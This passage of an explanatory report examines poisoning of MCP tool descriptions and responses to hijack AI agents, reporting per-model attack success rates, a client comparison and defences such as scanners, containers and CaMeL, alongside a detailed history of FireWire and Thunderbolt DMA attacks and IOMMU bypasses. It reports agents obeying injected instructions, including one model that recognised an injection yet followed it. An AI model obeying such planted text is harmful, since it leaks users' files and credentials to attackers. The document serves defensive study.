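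The population of servers is hard to study because it changes quickly. *Exposed by Design*, a 2026 assessment of servers reachable over the internet, reports that 41.6% of the servers it had confirmed disappeared between measurements about 72 hours apart.

### How often a poisoned tool succeeds

Poisoned tools are rare in registries, but their rarity is little guide to what happens when an agent attaches one. To measure that, Shaikh and Montaruli (2026) ran real attacks in an isolated setup for *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks*. Both work at the software company Dynatrace, and they presented the study in November 2026.

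The researchers tested 18 models in 45 attack scenarios, using eleven frameworks (libraries that developers use to build agents) and, as a baseline, a direct connection to OpenAI's programming interface. This gave 9,720 combinations. In each run, the agent had access to a normal server with five working tools and to a malicious server. A folder held a planted secret. The user's request was harmless. The researchers recorded whether the agent made a call that served the attacker and whether a test server received any data.

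Text from the malicious server entered the model's context through three fields. The model reads the tool's description while planning, the parameter descriptions while filling in arguments, and the tool's response while deciding what to do next. Shaikh and Montaruli inspected the code of all the frameworks and found none that checked this text for instructions.

The attacks succeeded in 2,113 (22.9%) of the 9,215 runs that produced a verdict. In 255 of these successes, the test server received the planted secret, and in another 487 it received a request without the secret. The remaining 1,371 counted as successes based only on a recorded tool call. Most of those calls went to a stand-in tool that logged the request and sent nothing further, so the rate of confirmed theft, just under 3% of runs, understates what a real attacker would have obtained.

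The choice of model mattered most. Attacks succeeded 0.4% of the time against Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, 1.5% against Claude Opus 4.8 and 1.9% against Claude Sonnet 5. The rate stayed below 5% for DeepSeek-R1 and Google's Gemma 3. It was 12.4% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, close to the rates for the older Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. It reached about 44% for DeepSeek-V3.2 and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, and 49.7% for Amazon's Nova Pro. Attacks succeeded twice as often against Mistral Large 3 as against Mistral Large 2, so larger or newer models weren't always safer.

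In four of its ten failures, Claude Sonnet 5 identified the text as a prompt injection but still carried out the instruction.

Most frameworks left an agent about as exposed as a direct connection without one. Eight frameworks and the direct connection all had rates between 23.4% and 26.1%. The exceptions came from design choices made for other reasons. Pydantic AI, at 16.6%, does not allow two tools with the same name, which blocked the 14 scenarios that reused a legitimate tool's name. AG2 had a rate of 4.6% because it rarely completed the calls that the attacks needed. The highest rate was 34.4%, for smolagents, which presents tools to the model as program code.

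However, the framework mattered more for some models than the averages across models show. Llama 4 Maverick's failure rate varied by 36.5 percentage points across the nine similar setups. The researchers' test code may also have raised the failure rates for five frameworks. When two tools shared a name, those frameworks would have failed or dropped one of them, but the test code kept the malicious version.

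A second full run gave almost the same overall rate and the same verdict in 93.5% of combinations. A low percentage therefore reflects mostly the same few scenarios succeeding each time, not a small random risk on each use. An attacker who finds a scenario that works on a particular model can probably rely on it. Shaikh and Montaruli took their scenarios from published techniques, and some models may have been trained on similar examples, so new attacks written against a specific model could succeed more often than the table of results suggests. The tests date from July 2026 and don't cover models released since.

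*Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) summarises MCPTox, a 2025 benchmark that found higher peak success rates. MCPTox tested 20 models on 1,312 malicious cases, and the highest success rate was 72.8%, for OpenAI's o1-mini. It counted the calls a model intended to make and did not check whether they ran. It also tested older models, so the difference can't be attributed to method alone.

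### Seven clients compared

People mostly use finished applications, which may add their own checks. Huang and colleagues tested seven of them in November 2025 with four kinds of poisoned tool. One was designed to read private files, one to log the user's other tool calls, one to produce a link with a disguised destination, and one to run a script from the internet. "Partial" means that the attack went ahead with warnings or limits.

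| Client | Model | Private files | Logging | Disguised link | Remote script |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Desktop | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Safe | Partial | Safe | Safe |
| Cursor | Several, by default setting | Unsafe | Unsafe | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| Cline | Claude Sonnet 4.5, Grok Code Fast 1 | Safe | Safe | Safe | Unsafe |
| Continue | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Safe | Safe | Partial | Safe |
| Gemini CLI | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Partial | Safe | Safe | Safe |
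| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Partial | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| Langflow | Claude Opus 4 | Partial | Partial | Safe | Partial |

Of the 28 results, 16 were safe, seven partial and five unsafe. Some of the safe results were not due to a defence. According to the researchers, Gemini CLI and Claude Code passed the link test because a text terminal can't produce clickable links. The paper recommends Cline as one of the two most secure clients and praises its consistency, even though Cline ran the remote script.

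Huang and colleagues conclude that the choice of client matters more than the choice of model. This conclusion seems to contradict Shaikh and Montaruli, but the evidence for it is weak because the clients did not all run the same model. Cursor, which failed every test, used several models under its default setting. No attack fully succeeded against the three clients that ran only Claude Sonnet 4.5, though each of these clients had one partial result. Huang and colleagues also attribute several of the safe results to the model's refusal, and they found that five of the seven clients did not check descriptions at all and the other two checked them only in part. Clients can add useful protection, but in late 2025 most of the protection came from the model.

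### Where responsibility went

Before publication, Shaikh and Montaruli sent five reports of their findings to four organisations, which rejected all five. LangChain's maintainers answered that the library is expected to pass on information exactly as the MCP server provides it, and that the library was not the right place for validation. Microsoft replied that an attacker targeting AutoGen, a related framework outside the main test, would already have to control the MCP server, and that AutoGen's documentation describes such servers as trusted. Haystack's maker, deepset, took much the same view but promised to explain the risk more clearly in its documentation.

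These answers resemble the USB Implementers Forum's advice to use trusted sources. Microsoft's point is correct for local servers, because somebody who installs a malicious one has already run the attacker's program, and poisoned text adds little to that. The argument is weaker for a remote server, whose operator has no access to the user's machine but can gain it through the agent with a poisoned description. A user might reasonably trust a remote weather service to report the weather but not to direct an agent that can read private files.

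### How far the comparison holds

A USB device that claims a false class makes the host choose the wrong driver, but the host can only choose from the drivers it has. A defender can therefore consider what a hostile device could do with each class. For example, a device posing as storage can offer infected files or malformed data, and one posing as a network adapter can redirect traffic. Some PCI Express devices could similarly switch off a memory check by claiming a particular feature, but that claim also had one fixed meaning.

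A tool description has no such list of possible effects. The description stays in the agent's context, so it can affect later decisions about unrelated tasks, and its effect depends on what else the agent can do. The same sentence might be harmless in an agent that only looks up train times but dangerous in one that can send email.

Among USB device classes, the keyboard comes closest to this. Keystrokes can express any command the user could type, and the operating system treats them as the user's own. Prompt injection involves the same confusion about who issued a command. But a device posing as a keyboard normally types without any information about what is on the screen, so its script may fail if the wrong window is open. A model, by contrast, can interpret a vague instruction, find the relevant file and adapt when the first attempt fails.

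Agents are better protected in one respect, because a model can refuse a malicious instruction. A keyboard driver accepts every well-formed keystroke, so a false keyboard works on any computer that accepts new keyboards. The best models in Shaikh and Montaruli's tests refused or ignored nearly all the published attacks. But this protection is a trained tendency that the user can't inspect, and it may change when the provider updates the model.

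### Fixed fields

The most direct way to copy USB would be to replace prose descriptions with fields that have a limited set of values. MCP's input schemas already limit a call's arguments this way, and a field that can only be true or false cannot contain a hidden instruction.

A server can fill in a fixed field falsely, for example by marking a tool that deletes files as read-only, just as a USB stick can declare itself a keyboard. The damage would then be easier to predict, because the host's developers know every decision that depends on the field. However, many servers leave the optional fields empty. Afsar (2026), in *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, probed 400 randomly chosen local servers and found that 58.8% of their tools omitted the safety annotations. The rate was 41.5% in a hand-picked set, so studies of well-known servers make omissions look rarer than they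 are. Annotations can also include prose in a title, and attacks through annotations succeeded in 24.3% of Shaikh and Montaruli's runs.

Under a stricter scheme, a standards body could define classes of tools, such as "weather lookup" or "send email", with fixed arguments. The agent host's developer would write the description for each class once, so the model would never need the server's text to use such a tool. This could work for common services, and it would make it easy to replace one weather server with another. It would exclude tools that nobody has standardised, and MCP became popular largely because developers can offer those without asking anyone. USB handles unusual devices through vendor-specific drivers, which someone has to write and install. The equivalent for agents would be a description that a person reviews before the model sees it, which would delay every new tool somewhat.

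### Scanning descriptions

A host can keep the prose descriptions and scan them for signs of an attack when it first loads them. Shaikh and Montaruli built a simple scanner to test the idea. It flagged descriptions that contained encoded text or patterns typical of instructions, or that were longer than 500 characters. It rejected 20 of the 45 attack scenarios and wrongly flagged nine (7.2%) of 125 harmless descriptions from ten public servers.

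The search for instructions made all 20 detections, and the other two checks added only false alarms. The 25 scenarios that got through either put their text outside the description or avoided the phrasing the scanner looked for. Six of the nine false alarms came from descriptions that named another tool from the same server, for example to say that it was better for text files. Such advice is useful to a model, and a scanner that blocked it would push honest authors to write worse descriptions.

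Because poisoned tools are rare, the scanner's 7.2% false-alarm rate means that most of its alarms would be false. Suppose one description in a thousand is poisoned, which is more than Kraishan's census found, and the scanner performs as it did in the test. Out of 10,000 descriptions, it would catch four or five of the ten poisoned ones and flag about 720 harmless ones. Fewer than one alarm in 150 would be real, and people who see that many false alarms soon stop reading them.

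A trained classifier might do better than fixed patterns. *Machine Learning-Based Detection of MCP Attacks* (2026) describes one built from 1,440 tool descriptions. The 485 malicious examples came from an earlier study and the rest from public code, so the classifier may partly learn to tell researchers' writing from developers' writing. Because about a third of the examples were malicious, a good score would not show how many false alarms to expect in a registry where almost every tool is harmless.

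Scanning takes little compute, since a host can do it once when it loads a tool, and it forces attackers to give up their crudest wording. It suits a registry with staff to review what the scanner flags better than a laptop user who just wants the tool to work. Antivirus programs have the same limitation with new malware, but the code they scan has a definite effect when it runs, while the effect of a sentence depends on the model that reads it.

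### Hiding the author's text from the model

An agent host could also withhold descriptions and give the model only the tool's name and the types of its arguments. This might be enough for the weather tool, since most models could guess what get_weather does with a location. The server still supplies the name, but the host can restrict it to a short string of letters and digits, which leaves little room for instructions.

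Hiding descriptions would cause more problems for other tools. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) examined 1,856 tools and found that 77.21% of parameter descriptions state operational constraints, which are rules for filling in the argument. Without them, a model might not know that a date must be in a certain format or that a limit may not exceed 100. It would make more failed calls and learn the rules from error messages, which the server also writes. Hiding a tool's main description would often do less harm, because 65.19% of tools give only their basic function there. But 7% include security guidance, and the paper proposes adding more of it, so hiding this text would remove a safeguard along with the risk.

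A host could have a second model rewrite each description before the main model sees it. The second model would be exposed to any malicious instructions in the original, but it would need no tools or access to private data, so an attack on it could do little beyond corrupting the rewritten text. A person can do this more reliably for a small number of tools. A company that gives its staff 20 approved tools can write the descriptions itself and update them when the tools change.

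None of this covers the third field in Shaikh and Montaruli's study. An agent calls a search tool to read the results, so a host that hid them would make the tool useless. Rewriting descriptions protects the agent when a tool is attached, but every later response brings in new text that nobody has reviewed.

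## Direct memory access and the IOMMU

A USB stick that poses as a keyboard can only send keystrokes, which the computer's own software then has to act on. A peripheral with direct memory access (DMA) can access memory without involving the operating system, so it can copy a password even while the screen is locked. FireWire and Thunderbolt gave external devices this ability. The IOMMU's address checks stopped the simple attacks that followed, but more elaborate ones got past them.

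### Why outside devices got access to memory

In the earliest personal computers, peripherals could not access memory. When a user saved a document, the processor read it from memory a few bytes at a time and passed each piece to the disk. *Exploitation from malicious PCI Express peripherals* (Rothwell, 2019) explains that processors do this badly because they move little data at a time and most of their circuitry is for calculation and control. With direct memory access (DMA), the device copies the data itself while the processor does other work.

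FireWire extended DMA to devices outside the case. Apple began developing it in 1985, and it became an industry standard in 1995. People used it mainly for camcorders and fast disks. Each request on the cable contained a memory address, and a controller chip in the computer could answer requests for roughly the first four gigabytes of memory without involving the operating system. According to *Memory Forensics over the IEEE 1394 Interface* (Witherden, 2010), FireWire devices could have worked without this feature, which only made transfers faster by sparing the processor an interruption and an extra copy of the data.

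Users had no reason to expect FireWire to differ from USB. Boileau (2006) pointed out in *Hit by a Bus* that people used the two in the same way, although FireWire worked like an expansion slot inside the computer.

Apple and Intel released Thunderbolt in 2011 with the same direct memory access as FireWire, and the FireWire attacks worked on it through an adapter. Few Windows computers had Thunderbolt until its third version adopted the USB-C connector at the end of 2015. It then spread to most new mid-range and expensive Windows laptops.

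### What the FireWire attacks could read

*Firewire/IEEE 1394 Considered Harmful to Physical Security* (Ruiu, 2004) was an early public warning. It announced Maximillian Dornseif's upcoming talk in Tokyo, "Owned by an iPod". iPods of the time connected by FireWire, and one with altered software could read and change the memory of the computer it was plugged into. The FireWire specification provided for this access, so there was no programming error to fix. Ruiu suggested disconnecting the FireWire ports inside the case or, on laptops that didn't need them, filling them with epoxy.

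*FireWire all your memory are belong to us* (Becher, Dornseif and Klein, 2005) lists what an attacker could do with a FireWire device. By reading memory, the device could capture the contents of the screen and search for text or encryption keys. By writing to memory, it could give a running program another user's privileges or insert code into it. Reading and writing both worked on FreeBSD and Mac OS, though not on Mac OS 10.3.9. Only writing worked on Linux, and neither worked on Windows XP.

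Windows XP blocked DMA except for devices that declared a storage protocol, and in 2006 Boileau demonstrated that an attacking computer could get access by identifying itself as an iPod. The USB keyboard trick exploits the same mistake, since the host bases its decision on information the device supplies. Boileau called the memory access "a feature, not a bug", much as Microsoft later described AutoRun.

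The same feature let investigators copy the memory of a running computer without installing anything on it. In Witherden's tests, four of seven common controllers delivered more than 30 megabytes a second, enough to copy four gigabytes in a little over two minutes. An attacker would need about that long alone with the machine, or less if they knew what to look for.

Microsoft's *Blocking the SBP-2 driver and Thunderbolt controllers* gave the option to disable FireWire storage and Thunderbolt altogether on computers with BitLocker, the disk encryption built into Windows. This removed the risk but also made the devices unusable.

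### How an IOMMU checks a request

An IOMMU sits between peripherals and memory and translates the addresses that devices use. Intel and AMD began adding IOMMUs to their processors around 2008. According to Rothwell, they wanted to let virtual machines (simulated computers running inside a real one) use physical devices directly, and protection against malicious devices was a later use.

Computers divide memory into pages, usually of 4,096 bytes, and the operating system keeps a table of the pages that a device may use. For example, to have a network card send a packet that starts at byte 512 of memory page 9,000, a driver first opens a mapping by adding an entry to the card's table. The entry links page 35, a number that applies only to this card, to memory page 9,000 and makes that memory read-only for the card. The driver then gives the card the address 143,872, which is 35 × 4,096 + 512.

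When the card requests that address, the IOMMU identifies the card by an ID number in the request and looks in the card's table. It splits the address into page 35 and position 512, finds that page 35 maps to memory page 9,000, confirms that the card may read it, and fetches the data from position 512 of that page. If the card requests page 36, which has no entry, or tries to write to page 35, the IOMMU blocks the request. Once the card reports that it has sent the packet, the driver closes the mapping by deleting the entry.

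A fast network card in a data centre can handle up to 60 million packets a second, so consulting the full table each time would take too long. The IOMMU therefore keeps recent translations in a small cache. To close a mapping completely, the operating system has to both delete the table entry and clear the cached copy.

In 2012, macOS 10.8.2 became the first operating system to turn on the IOMMU by default to protect against malicious peripherals. Many attacks stopped working, and even people who built attack tools concluded that the IOMMU had solved the problem.

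### Thunderclap's working network card

Markettos, Rothwell, Watson and four colleagues tested that conclusion in the Thunderclap study, presented at the NDSS security conference in February 2019. Earlier attack devices had mostly requested one address after another to see which ones the computer would answer. A working network card has more opportunities to attack, because the operating system must open some memory to it and keep exchanging data with it.

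The researchers built such a card from an FPGA, a chip whose circuits can be reconfigured, and a software model of a common Intel network card. The operating systems loaded their usual driver for the Intel card and exchanged ordinary network traffic with the imitation. Because software controlled the imitation's behaviour, the researchers could then add malicious behaviour one step at a time. They put the hardware in a Thunderbolt dock and also designed a projector and a charger around it, but did not fully engineer these as products.

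The researchers tested nine laptops, desktops and servers. Several of the operating systems supported the IOMMU but left it off, including a version of Red Hat Enterprise Linux that had a formal security certificate. The researchers turned it on before testing those systems, so the Linux and FreeBSD results show better protection than most users would have had.

| System | IOMMU by default | Tables | What the fake device could reach |
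|---|---|---|---|
| Windows 7, 8.1, 10 Home and Pro | Not used | None | All memory |
| Windows 10 Enterprise | Off, optional | One shared by all devices | Almost all memory |
| macOS 10.10 to 10.13 | On | One shared by all devices | Private network traffic; administrator control before 10.12.4 |
| FreeBSD 11, TrueOS 10.3 | Off | One per device | Other network traffic; administrator control |
| Ubuntu, Fedora, Red Hat Linux | Off | One per device | Private network traffic and kernel data; all memory if the hardware supported device translation |

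The attacks on Windows required no working network card, since a simple device could read and change memory at will. Windows' only defence was a prompt asking the user to approve a new Thunderbolt device. Windows 10 Enterprise used the IOMMU only for an optional feature that keeps encryption keys and similar secrets in a separate container, which left the main system exposed. These results were the most serious for users, but they are weak evidence of the IOMMU's own limits, which the results from the other three systems show better.

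### Sixteen buffers on a page

macOS and FreeBSD keep network packets in buffers of 256 bytes, and a page of 4,096 bytes holds sixteen of them. The IOMMU can only open whole pages. When the driver gives the card one buffer, the card can therefore also reach the other fifteen, or 3,840 bytes that it has no need for. Those neighbours may contain traffic from another network connection, including the readable text of messages that the computer sends through an encrypted private network (a VPN).

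Much of the danger came from the packet buffers that the card was meant to access. Each buffer begins with information for the operating system, which in some buffers includes the address of a routine that the kernel, the core of the operating system, runs when it has finished with the packet. The fake card could replace that address to choose which code the kernel ran. The researchers used this to open a terminal with full administrator rights on macOS, and a similar attack worked on FreeBSD. An IOMMU that could limit the card's access to exactly the buffer's 256 bytes would not have stopped the attack, because the address was inside those bytes.

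Linux kept such addresses on a separate page, which blocked this attack, though the researchers could not tell whether its developers had intended that. But the Linux driver they studied took its 2,048-byte packet buffers from the kernel's general supply of memory. Each buffer filled half a page, so an unrelated part of the kernel could use the other half. In one case, that half held a table of routines for rewriting network addresses. The card had permission to change the table and could in principle have redirected the computer's traffic.

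### One table for every device

macOS used a single table for all devices, so when it opened memory to one device it opened it to every other. A network card could read what was on the display and what the user typed on a USB keyboard. The network buffers were even more exposed, because macOS opened all of them during startup and never closed them.

To demonstrate this, the researchers set up a VPN on a Mac's built-in network port and sent a secret message through it. They plugged in the fake card, which reported the identity of an Apple-approved device. The card had no part in the VPN connection, but it found readable text from the VPN in memory because the Mac had decrypted the data in buffers that every device could see.

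FreeBSD and Linux had a separate IOMMU table for each device. On FreeBSD, a device that only probed memory could not access any, and one that claimed to be a network card but did not behave like one lost its driver. The fake network card got access to memory because it behaved like a real one.

Devices with separate tables can still share the IOMMU's cache. *Beyond the Bermuda Triangle of Contention* (2025) reviews later studies in which researchers used this cache to extract sensitive information or pass hidden messages between devices. These attacks are less direct than reading another device's buffer.

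### Mappings left open

Clearing the cache is slow, so an operating system may delete a mapping but clear the cached copy later. Until then, the device can still use the old translation, even if the memory now holds something else.

A device can also keep a mapping open by not reporting that it has finished its work. Linux left a packet's page open to the network card until the card reported sending the packet, since a busy card might still need the data. The fake card accepted packets but didn't report sending them. As Linux reused other parts of the same pages, the card saw unencrypted VPN traffic and messages between programs on the computer. Some programs send login keys through the channel that carried those messages.

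Clearing the cache promptly would not stop the second method, because Linux had not begun to close the mapping. Giving each packet its own page would make the delay much less useful to an attacker, since the card would keep access only to a packet it had already received.

### Devices that translate their own addresses

On Linux, the fake card could also avoid the check completely. PCI Express has Address Translation Services, which let a device store translations and mark its requests as already translated. The IOMMU then lets those requests through without translating them again. According to Watson's lecture, one reason for this design is that in a server with several processors, a device can avoid a slow trip between processors by looking up addresses locally.

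Linux enabled the feature for any device that declared support for it in its self-description. The fake card had no access to memory until it made this declaration, after which it could read and write anywhere. PCI Express had another control that could block such requests, but it was off by default.

This bypass needed hardware support for the feature, and only two test machines, a server and a Dell laptop, had it. macOS and FreeBSD did not support the feature, so the attack could not work on them.

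The IOMMU worked as specified. The error was letting an untrusted device control whether the check applied to it. *IOTLB-SC* (2022) traces other published bypasses to similar causes, always either a misconfigured IOMMU or a software flaw.

### Three recommendations and their cost

Watson and his colleagues recommended that operating systems expose only the data a peripheral needs, with the tightest permissions that still let it work. They also wanted systems to destroy each mapping completely before using the data or reusing the memory. Otherwise a network card could, for example, change a packet's source address after the firewall had approved it. They recommended giving each device its own table so that a malicious one could not easily interfere with the rest.

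The last measure takes only small changes to the operating system and barely affects speed, but a PCI Express device can get around it by forging another device's ID when it writes to memory.

To expose less data, developers would have to redesign the network buffers so that packets and kernel metadata lie on different pages, and then adapt the drivers. Spreading data over more pages also uses more memory and requires more mappings, which take up more space in the IOMMU's cache.

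Clearing the cache immediately requires only trivial code changes, but earlier research by Markuze, Morrison and Tsafrir found that it can cut throughput by up to 80% in high-performance workloads. That is an upper limit for very demanding uses, so it would be a poor reason to leave a laptop's Thunderbolt port unprotected.

Intel's engineers limited the overhead by applying stricter protections only to external devices. *Bounce buffer for untrusted devices* (Lu, 2019) proposed these changes to Linux two weeks after the Thunderclap presentation. If a transfer to or from an external device filled only part of a page, the kernel would copy the data through a separate page and give the device access only to that page, so the device could not reach other data on the original page. Linux would also clear cached mappings immediately for these devices. Lu reported a little overhead and no problems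 that users noticed.

Copying works best for devices that move small amounts of data through the same buffers. Watson and his colleagues recorded which addresses devices used under ordinary workloads. Network cards repeatedly used fairly small areas of memory, while graphics cards used a much wider range, often in small blocks surrounded by memory they never touched. Thousands or millions of separate mappings would overwhelm the IOMMU's cache, which held 64 entries in one IOMMU that earlier researchers measured.

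Data centres face the same trade-off. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026) describes virtual machines whose memory is encrypted and closed to devices, so the virtual machines exchange data with devices by copying it through shared pages. AMD's newer processors let a device skip the copying if it proves its identity and which firmware it is running to the virtual machine, which then has to trust the device with its private memory.

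Hardware that protected exact ranges of bytes could avoid some of this copying, but current protection works by page. *CAPIO* (2025) describes a related problem with device controls. A program may need direct access to a harmless control that shares a page with a dangerous one. The paper proposes extra hardware to separate the two.

### What the vendors changed

The researchers began contacting vendors in 2016, more than two years before they published. In macOS 10.12.4, Apple blocked the route to administrator control by scrambling the routine's address with a secret value and moving the flags the attack relied on out of the card's reach. Other fields stayed exposed. The researchers preferred the Linux layout, but Apple apparently considered it too large a change to its network code.

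Apple's *Direct memory access protections for Mac computers* explains that newer Macs, which use Apple's own processors, have a separate IOMMU for every component that can use DMA, including each Thunderbolt port. Each IOMMU has its own tables, so a peripheral can no longer read memory that macOS opened for another. If a device requests memory outside its mappings, the Mac deliberately halts with a kernel panic. Separate tables alone do not stop a peripheral from reading other data on a page opened for it.

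In 2018, Microsoft accepted that defending against DMA attacks was its responsibility and introduced Kernel DMA Protection in Windows 10 version 1803. Windows now uses the IOMMU to confine an external device to its assigned memory if the device's driver supports this. According to Microsoft's *Kernel DMA Protection*, a device with an incompatible driver cannot start until an authorised user signs in or unlocks the screen. It then keeps working even if the user locks the screen again.

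This default guards against someone who plugs in a device while the owner is away. It offers less protection to a signed-in user who borrows a dock with an incompatible driver. Organisations can choose a stricter rule. The US defence baseline for Windows 11, as given in Tenable's *Windows 11 Kernel (Direct Memory Access) DMA Protection must be enabled*, requires blocking all incompatible external devices.

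The feature also does not cover FireWire or older laptop card slots such as ExpressCard, and it does not protect the computer while it starts up. It needs support from the computer's firmware, so laptops sold before version 1803 did not get it through a Windows update alone. It turns on automatically on computers that support it. When the feature was new, Microsoft confirmed to the Thunderclap researchers that data sharing a memory page with a device's buffer remained a concern.

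Intel changed Linux to turn on the IOMMU for Thunderbolt devices and to reject addresses that the devices claim to have already translated. Both changes arrived in version 5.0, according to the researchers' own summary, Light Blue Touchpaper's *Struck by a Thunderbolt*. Linux kernel documentation's *USB4 and Thunderbolt* now describes the IOMMU as automatic on supported computers, which began to appear in 2018. It calls the older levels of user approval "redundant" on these machines, and some manufacturers ship them with approval turned off. The Thunderclap results don't justify going that far, since the fake card did much of its damage with an IOMMU running.

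The FreeBSD project replied that it did not treat attacks by malicious peripherals as security problems, though it asked for the paper. One large laptop maker decided to study the attacks before adding Thunderbolt to new products. The work also led to changes in the later USB4 specification, according to Watson.

### Firmware that left the IOMMU inactive

An operating system can set up IOMMU protection only after it has started. Until then, the computer depends on its firmware, and a device that gains access to memory can change the code that will later enforce the protection. Several of the IOMMU bypasses published before Thunderclap exploited this period.

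Microsoft's *Kernel DMA Protection (Memory Access Protection) for OEMs* requires computer makers to provide firmware that isolates devices' buffers before Windows takes over. If the protection is off, the firmware must record this in the computer's security log.

CERT Coordination Center's *Vulnerability in UEFI firmware modules prevents IOMMU initialization on some UEFI-based motherboards* (December 17, 2025) disclosed that some motherboards reported this protection as active without properly turning on the IOMMU, so a malicious PCI Express device could read or change memory before the operating system loaded. The owner would have seen the right option enabled in the settings, and the firmware would have falsely indicated to Windows that the protection was active.

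The flaw affected boards from ASRock, ASUS, GIGABYTE and MSI. ASUS listed 13 families of Intel chipsets, and GIGABYTE released updates for Intel and AMD boards. Intel, AMD and Supermicro reported that they were not affected. CERT's notice, last revised on December 22, still listed the status of 14 of its 24 companies as unknown, including Dell, HP and Lenovo. GIGABYTE rated the flaw medium severity because an attacker has to attach hardware to the machine.

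Nick Peterson and Mohamed Al-Sharifi of Riot Games found the flaw while looking for cheats in video games. Players of the company's games had been using DMA cards to read a game's memory without running a program that anti-cheat software could find. In a company post, Al-Sharifi compared the IOMMU to a bouncer who appeared to be on duty but was asleep. Cheaters willingly install the malicious device in their own computers, but the same gap would help someone who tampered with another person's machine.

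Riot began requiring some players to update their firmware before they could start its game Valorant. It tightened its checks again in May 2026 with an update that blocked most of the cheating cards posing as storage drives, according to PC Gamer's *Riot taunts would-be hackers using physical hardware to cheat* (2026). Expensive cards of this kind were evidently still in use months after the firmware repairs.

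Murphy (2022), in *thunderbolt*, called Linux's indicator of DMA protection "far too optimistic" because it could report protection when the computer had an IOMMU that did not cover the Thunderbolt device. Testing whether the IOMMU blocks a forbidden request therefore gives stronger evidence of protection than checking a setting.

### The channel that has to stay open

Even an IOMMU that starts on time and covers every device must let a peripheral access the memory it needs for its work. Watson and his colleagues compare this shared memory to system calls, the requests that programs make to the kernel. Developers have spent decades hardening the kernel against malicious system calls, but device drivers have had much less scrutiny, and the people who wrote them generally trusted the hardware. An attacker can also choose which driver handles a malicious device by making the device report the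 matching ID.

In 2017, Gal Beniamini of Google's Project Zero took control of phones' Wi-Fi chips by radio and used them to attack the main processor. Many Android phones did not use an IOMMU, so the chip could reach the system's memory directly. On iPhones, which did use one, Beniamini exploited a flaw in how the driver handled the list of buffers it shared with the chip, as Watson recounts.

Thunderclap found that isolation stops a device from directly reading memory closed to it, but the device can still attack through the channel it is allowed to use. For example, an IOMMU that lets a network card write to a buffer cannot determine whether the driver can safely act on what the card writes there.

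## Isolating tools from an agent's data and from each other

An agent, like a computer that accepts peripherals, needs two boundaries. One limits what a server's program can reach on the user's machine, and the other limits what the server's text can make the model do. Operating systems already provide good tools for the first. The second is harder, and most work on it dates from 2025 and 2026.

### What a container can stop

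A container limits a program to the files, network connections and other programs that its operator makes available. Suppose a user attaches two local MCP servers, a mail server and a weather server from an unknown author. The agent host starts each in its own container. The weather server gets none of the user's files and can contact only its forecasting service. The mail server gets the login token for the mail account and can contact only the mail provider.

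If the weather program is malicious, running it in a container keeps it from reading the user's documents or copying the mail token. This makes launch commands much less dangerous, because the program still runs but has little to steal. It could still waste computing power, and because containers on one machine share the operating system's kernel, a kernel bug could let it escape. A container is the agent protection most like an IOMMU, since the operating system checks each request against a list and doesn't have to judge the program's purpose.

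MCP does not provide containers. *Systematization of Knowledge* (Gaire, Gyawali and colleagues, 2025) describes the agent host as the security boundary, so the host's developers have to add containers. *Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026) reports that production systems commonly use file and network sandboxes, and that agents such as Claude Code typically combine a sandbox with rules that check each command against a list of patterns or prompt the user.

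The pattern rules are a weaker layer than the sandbox. In March 2026, Claude Code let some chained commands through because a fault made it check only the first command in the chain. Even without such a fault, matching a command's text can't show what a permitted program will do once it starts. A sandbox works regardless of what the program tries to do, because it blocks the file access itself.

The operator still has to choose the limits. A coding tool needs to read the project, but giving it access to the whole home folder barely contains it. Operating-system sandboxes usually set the permitted folders when a program starts. Zhou and colleagues instead give the program a token for one folder. The program can narrow the token to a single file before passing it on, but can't widen it.

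### Narrow credentials and MCP Apps frames

A container on a laptop does not restrict a remote server, whose access to the user's accounts depends on the credentials it holds. If a mail server only has to search messages, giving it a read-only token prevents a malicious operator or a misled agent from using the server to send mail from the user's account.

The July 2026 version of MCP tightened the handling of credentials. According to the Model Context Protocol post on the release candidate, a client must check which login service sent a response and must tie each stored credential to the service that issued it. These rules address mix-up attacks, in which a client confuses one login service with another. Such attacks are more of a problem for MCP because one client often deals with many servers. The rules help keep a credential from reaching the wrong service, but they don't limit what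 the credential allows, so somebody still has to choose a read-only token.

The same release includes MCP Apps, an extension that lets a server supply an interactive page, such as a weather map. The agent host displays the page in a sandboxed frame, which the browser isolates from the rest of the application. Tools declare their page templates in advance, so the host can review them before anything runs. When the user clicks a button, the frame sends the host an ordinary MCP message, which goes through the same consent and logging as a direct tool call.

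The frame should therefore stop a weather map from reading the conversation around it or using the mail tool unnoticed. It doesn't stop the map from showing the user a false message, and it doesn't affect text that the server sends to the model.

### One context for both tools

Suppose the user asks the agent to look up tomorrow's weather and email it to a colleague. The weather server returns the temperature, followed by an instruction to forward the user's latest invoices to an outside address. The host adds all of this to the model's context. If the model follows the instruction, it uses the mail tool to find the invoices and send them. The mail server receives well-formed requests from the right host with a valid token, so it carries them out. The attacker gets the invoices even though neither server's container failed.

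*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) notes that if a sandbox's rules permit outgoing mail, injected text can still get sensitive data out in a plausible email.

The shared context resembles the single IOMMU table in older versions of macOS. Apple could split that table by device, but an agent host has no such table to split. An IOMMU can reject a request by checking memory addresses and permissions, without examining the memory's contents, but text in a context has no addresses or permissions to check. The model uses all of the text to produce each word of its output, and nobody can reliably trace a tool call back to the sentence that caused it.

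The malicious network card read other devices' data directly, whereas the weather server reaches the mail only by getting the model, which has permission to use both tools, to act for it. Security researchers call a program in the model's position a confused deputy.

The simplest protection is to remove the mail tool whenever the user's request doesn't need it. A defence called Tool Filter has a model choose the necessary tools at the start and hides the rest. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of it on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 tasks in simulated office, travel, banking and Slack environments, with attacks hidden in the data. Tool Filter cut successful attacks from 152 to 20, but it can't protect Dana's colleague, because that request needs the mail tool.

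### CaMeL plans before it reads

CaMeL, which researchers at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich published in 2025, keeps untrusted text away from the model that chooses the tools. It builds on a 2023 proposal by Simon Willison to divide an agent between two models. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how it works:

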